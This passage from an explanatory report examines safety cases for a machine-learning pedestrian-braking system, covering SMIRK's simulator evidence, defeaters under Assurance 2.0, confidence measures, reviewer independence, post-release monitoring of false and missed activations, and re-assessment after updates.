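One of the two collisions with pedestrians needs more explanation. The pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second before impact. Full braking should have slowed it much more, as it did in the other collision, where the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second.

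Borg and colleagues report no delay in braking in either case, but they measured the delay from when the radar first reported a time to collision below four seconds. If the radar reported the danger late, their measurement wouldn't include that delay.

### How far the evidence extends

The evidence supports the claim that, in the simulator, SMIRK usually brakes for pedestrians who resemble those in its training data. The results for the construction worker cast doubt on the broader claim that it recognises pedestrians of any appearance. The evidence on false activation shows only that SMIRK ignored a few plain, moving shapes.

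Borg and colleagues' lesson about synthetic data helps explain this weakness. In images of real roads, every hedge, sign and shadow is a negative example, something the model should learn to ignore. In their scripted scenes, almost nothing varies naturally except the movement of the clouds. They found that the model needed images of cylinders to learn to distinguish pedestrians from shapes. How to specify negative examples for synthetic data remains an open question.

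The simulated radar was also simple, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, they found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in different simulators. SMIRK's evidence therefore applies only to the simulator used.

When the developers applied the check for unfamiliar images to the whole image, it showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but couldn't reliably reject shapes. They therefore applied it only to the area around each detected object, which reduced false detections but gave up a possible way of noticing that the car had left its operational design domain. They also switched the check off for objects less than 10 metres away, where it was unreliable.

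AMLAS requires developers to show that the test platform represents the one on which the system will operate. This is easy for SMIRK, because it is tested and operated in the same simulator. For a real car, this would be one of the hardest claims to support, and SMIRK's safety case provides no evidence for it.

### Searching for defeaters

Under Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, developers look for defeaters, which are reasons an argument may fail. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), proposes recording defeaters in the safety case, along with how the developers dealt with them.

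*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. The high miss rate for the construction worker is one, because it contradicts the claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever they wear. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. The lack of stationary shapes in the 13 scenarios is one, because SMIRK might ignore such shapes correctly but the tests can't show whether it does.

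According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim becomes unsupported if investigation confirms an exploratory defeater, and false if it confirms an exact one. Developers who can't resolve a doubt must openly accept it as a remaining risk or change the system.

Developers can search a safety case for weaknesses more systematically with a list of common ones. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts these weaknesses into seven categories, including logical fallacies.

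### A self-driving case with 150 parts

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a system made by the British company Wayve. A single neural network performs the whole driving task. They divided the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe in three steps:

1. They separated requirements, testing and operation after release.
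2. They divided these phases into 15 activities, such as test planning.
3. For each activity, they made claims about the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation, and about the quality of the evidence for each.

Each activity has ten smaller cases, which makes at least 150 in total. The published examples rely on documents, audits and CVs. For instance, to show that suitable people plan the tests, the developers provide the test manager's CV and a report confirming that the manager is qualified.

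A qualified manager makes good testing more likely, but the manager's qualifications are not evidence of how often a car brakes for shadows. The published evidence includes no rate for false or missed activation, and the case study doesn't work through any defeaters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence, and they plan to look for quantitative ones.

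The 150 parts may help a company notice a missing document or an activity nobody is responsible for. The company would still need measurements of how the car behaves to support claims about false and missed activation.

### Putting a number on confidence

Under AMLAS, developers can add arguments explaining why particular evidence deserves confidence, and reviewers judge whether those arguments are convincing. AMLAS doesn't reduce the safety case to one score.

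Another method counts defeaters. As *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains, a "Baconian probability" of 9|10 means that developers have resolved nine out of ten defeaters, not that the claim is 90 per cent likely to be true. The remaining defeater could be a minor gap in the records or a failure to detect construction workers. Developers could also add 90 easy defeaters and resolve them all, which would raise the score to 99|100 without making the car safer.

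*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording how serious each defeater is and why the developers included or dismissed it, so that reviewers can check the developers' reasoning.

Assurance 2.0 treats the support for a claim, its defeaters and the remaining doubts separately. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can express confidence. Developers can still attach probabilities to particular claims.

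Suppose engineers have 95 per cent confidence in a limit on the miss rate, provided that their tests represent real roads. If they are only 80 per cent confident that the tests do, their doubts of 5 and 20 per cent add up to 25 per cent, so they can justify only 75 per cent confidence in the limit for real roads. The 80 per cent is usually a judgement, so the result is less certain than its precision suggests.

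### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The company that wants to sell a system usually writes its safety case, and may collect only evidence that supports release. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod aircraft as an example of the confirmation bias that can arise when people try only to prove a claim. It examines whether language models can help by suggesting defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case) that the developers missed.

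SMIRK's safety case shows how a conclusion can influence the argument for it without anyone being dishonest. The project's main technical contribution was a mechanism for rejecting unfamiliar images, and the narrow "only if" requirement discussed earlier fits that mechanism better than it fits the hazard of ghost braking.

Independent review is the usual reply to this objection, and SMIRK's developers used it. Reviewers from the partner organisations separately inspected the requirements and the data specification, then compared their findings. As a result, the developers added requirements about pedestrians' size and appearance.

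They also used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. In a simple version of this method, two reviewers each find ten problems, five of which are the same. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. The reviewers have found 15 different problems between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kind of problem.

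The engineers who carried out the separate verification found the extra misses for the construction worker but still accepted a result that met only the looser of two conflicting limits. They were independent of the model's developers, but their company was a partner in the project.

Reviewers with no stake in the project would be more independent, but they often arrive late, when changes are expensive. Publishing the evidence lets more people check it. SMIRK's data and code are public, so outsiders can find gaps its reviewers missed. However, the industrial partners worried so much about liability that the developers largely removed the record of who contributed what.

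The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a safety case when developers can choose the limits after seeing the results. It is much weaker when they fix the limits in advance and outsiders can repeat the tests.

### Monitoring both errors after release

A safety case can become false when roads, users or software change. Under UL 4600, developers attach safety performance indicators to the safety case's claims. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that each indicator has a limit, and that crossing it means the system has violated the claim. Indicators can also test assumptions, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026).

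A braking system could use indicators such as these:

| Error | Early warning | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| False activation | Detections that vanish within a few images and match no radar object | Needless braking per 100,000 hours |
| Missed activation | Pedestrians whom the system first detects unusually late | Crashes or hard braking by the driver without an activation |

The limits have to allow for chance. In the earlier example, the carmaker allows one false activation in 100,000 hours. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they cover 300,000 hours in 30 days, so a system at exactly the allowed rate would produce three false activations on average. If the carmaker investigates whenever it counts seven or more, a system at the allowed rate would trigger an investigation in about 3 per cent of months, and a system at three times that rate would trigger one in about 79 per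 cent.

Missed activations are much harder to monitor. With one demand in 10,000 hours, the same cars would meet about 30 demands a month. The limit in the earlier example was one miss in 2,500 demands. Even if the system missed 1 in 100, 25 times the limit, there would be only a 26 per cent chance of any miss in a given month.

That assumes the carmaker learns of every miss, but some misses will leave no record, as with silent running. A month without reported misses is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, but even one confirmed miss deserves investigation. Late detections can give an earlier warning because they also occur in harmless encounters with pedestrians. Engineers still need to show that late detections predict actual misses.

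The carmaker also has to examine false and missed activations together because, as with the Tesla complaints, fewer reports of false braking after an update may only mean that the car brakes less readily.

### Reporting problems and acting on them

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes monitoring and reporting as part of a United Nations approach to assessing automated vehicles. They are meant to detect early when a vehicle responds differently from the system that passed its assessment, including after an over-the-air update.

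*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies this idea to BMW's Personal Pilot L3, an automated driving system. For example, a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every manoeuvre in which a customer's car puts itself into a minimal-risk condition. The paper reports that all monitored parameters are within expected norms. This is encouraging, but the statement doesn't include a rate for false or missed activation, so outsiders can't compare either rate with a limit.

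Developers should decide in advance what to do when an indicator crosses its limit. They might restore the previous software, restrict the function to certain conditions or switch it off. Switching it off would stop false activations but cause missed ones, so the right response depends on how much harm each type of error is causing.

After release, crossing a limit can directly refute a claim in a qualitative safety case, but a long period without problems can increase confidence only indirectly, through periodic reviews.

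### Reviewing each update

Some problems found during use require more than correcting the model. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The developers hadn't identified this hazard during design, so they had to re-evaluate their hazard analysis.

Chen and colleagues' process for changing a vehicle after release includes an impact assessment, repeated testing and an update to the safety case. Developers have to identify which claims rely on the part they changed. Even a small change to the data can affect a large part of the case, and earlier test statistics don't automatically apply to a retrained model.

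If SMIRK's developers added images of the construction worker to the training data, they would have to retrain the detector and the network that rejects unfamiliar images, choose both thresholds again, and repeat the model tests and all 38 scenarios. Accepting more unusual clothing might also make the system accept more harmless shapes, so they would need to test for false activations as well as missed pedestrians.

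If the developers added the only construction worker in the simulator's catalogue to the training data, they would also lose their independent test of the problem they were trying to fix. Detecting him would no longer show that SMIRK can recognise construction workers absent from its training data. They would need to create at least one new construction worker figure to support that claim.
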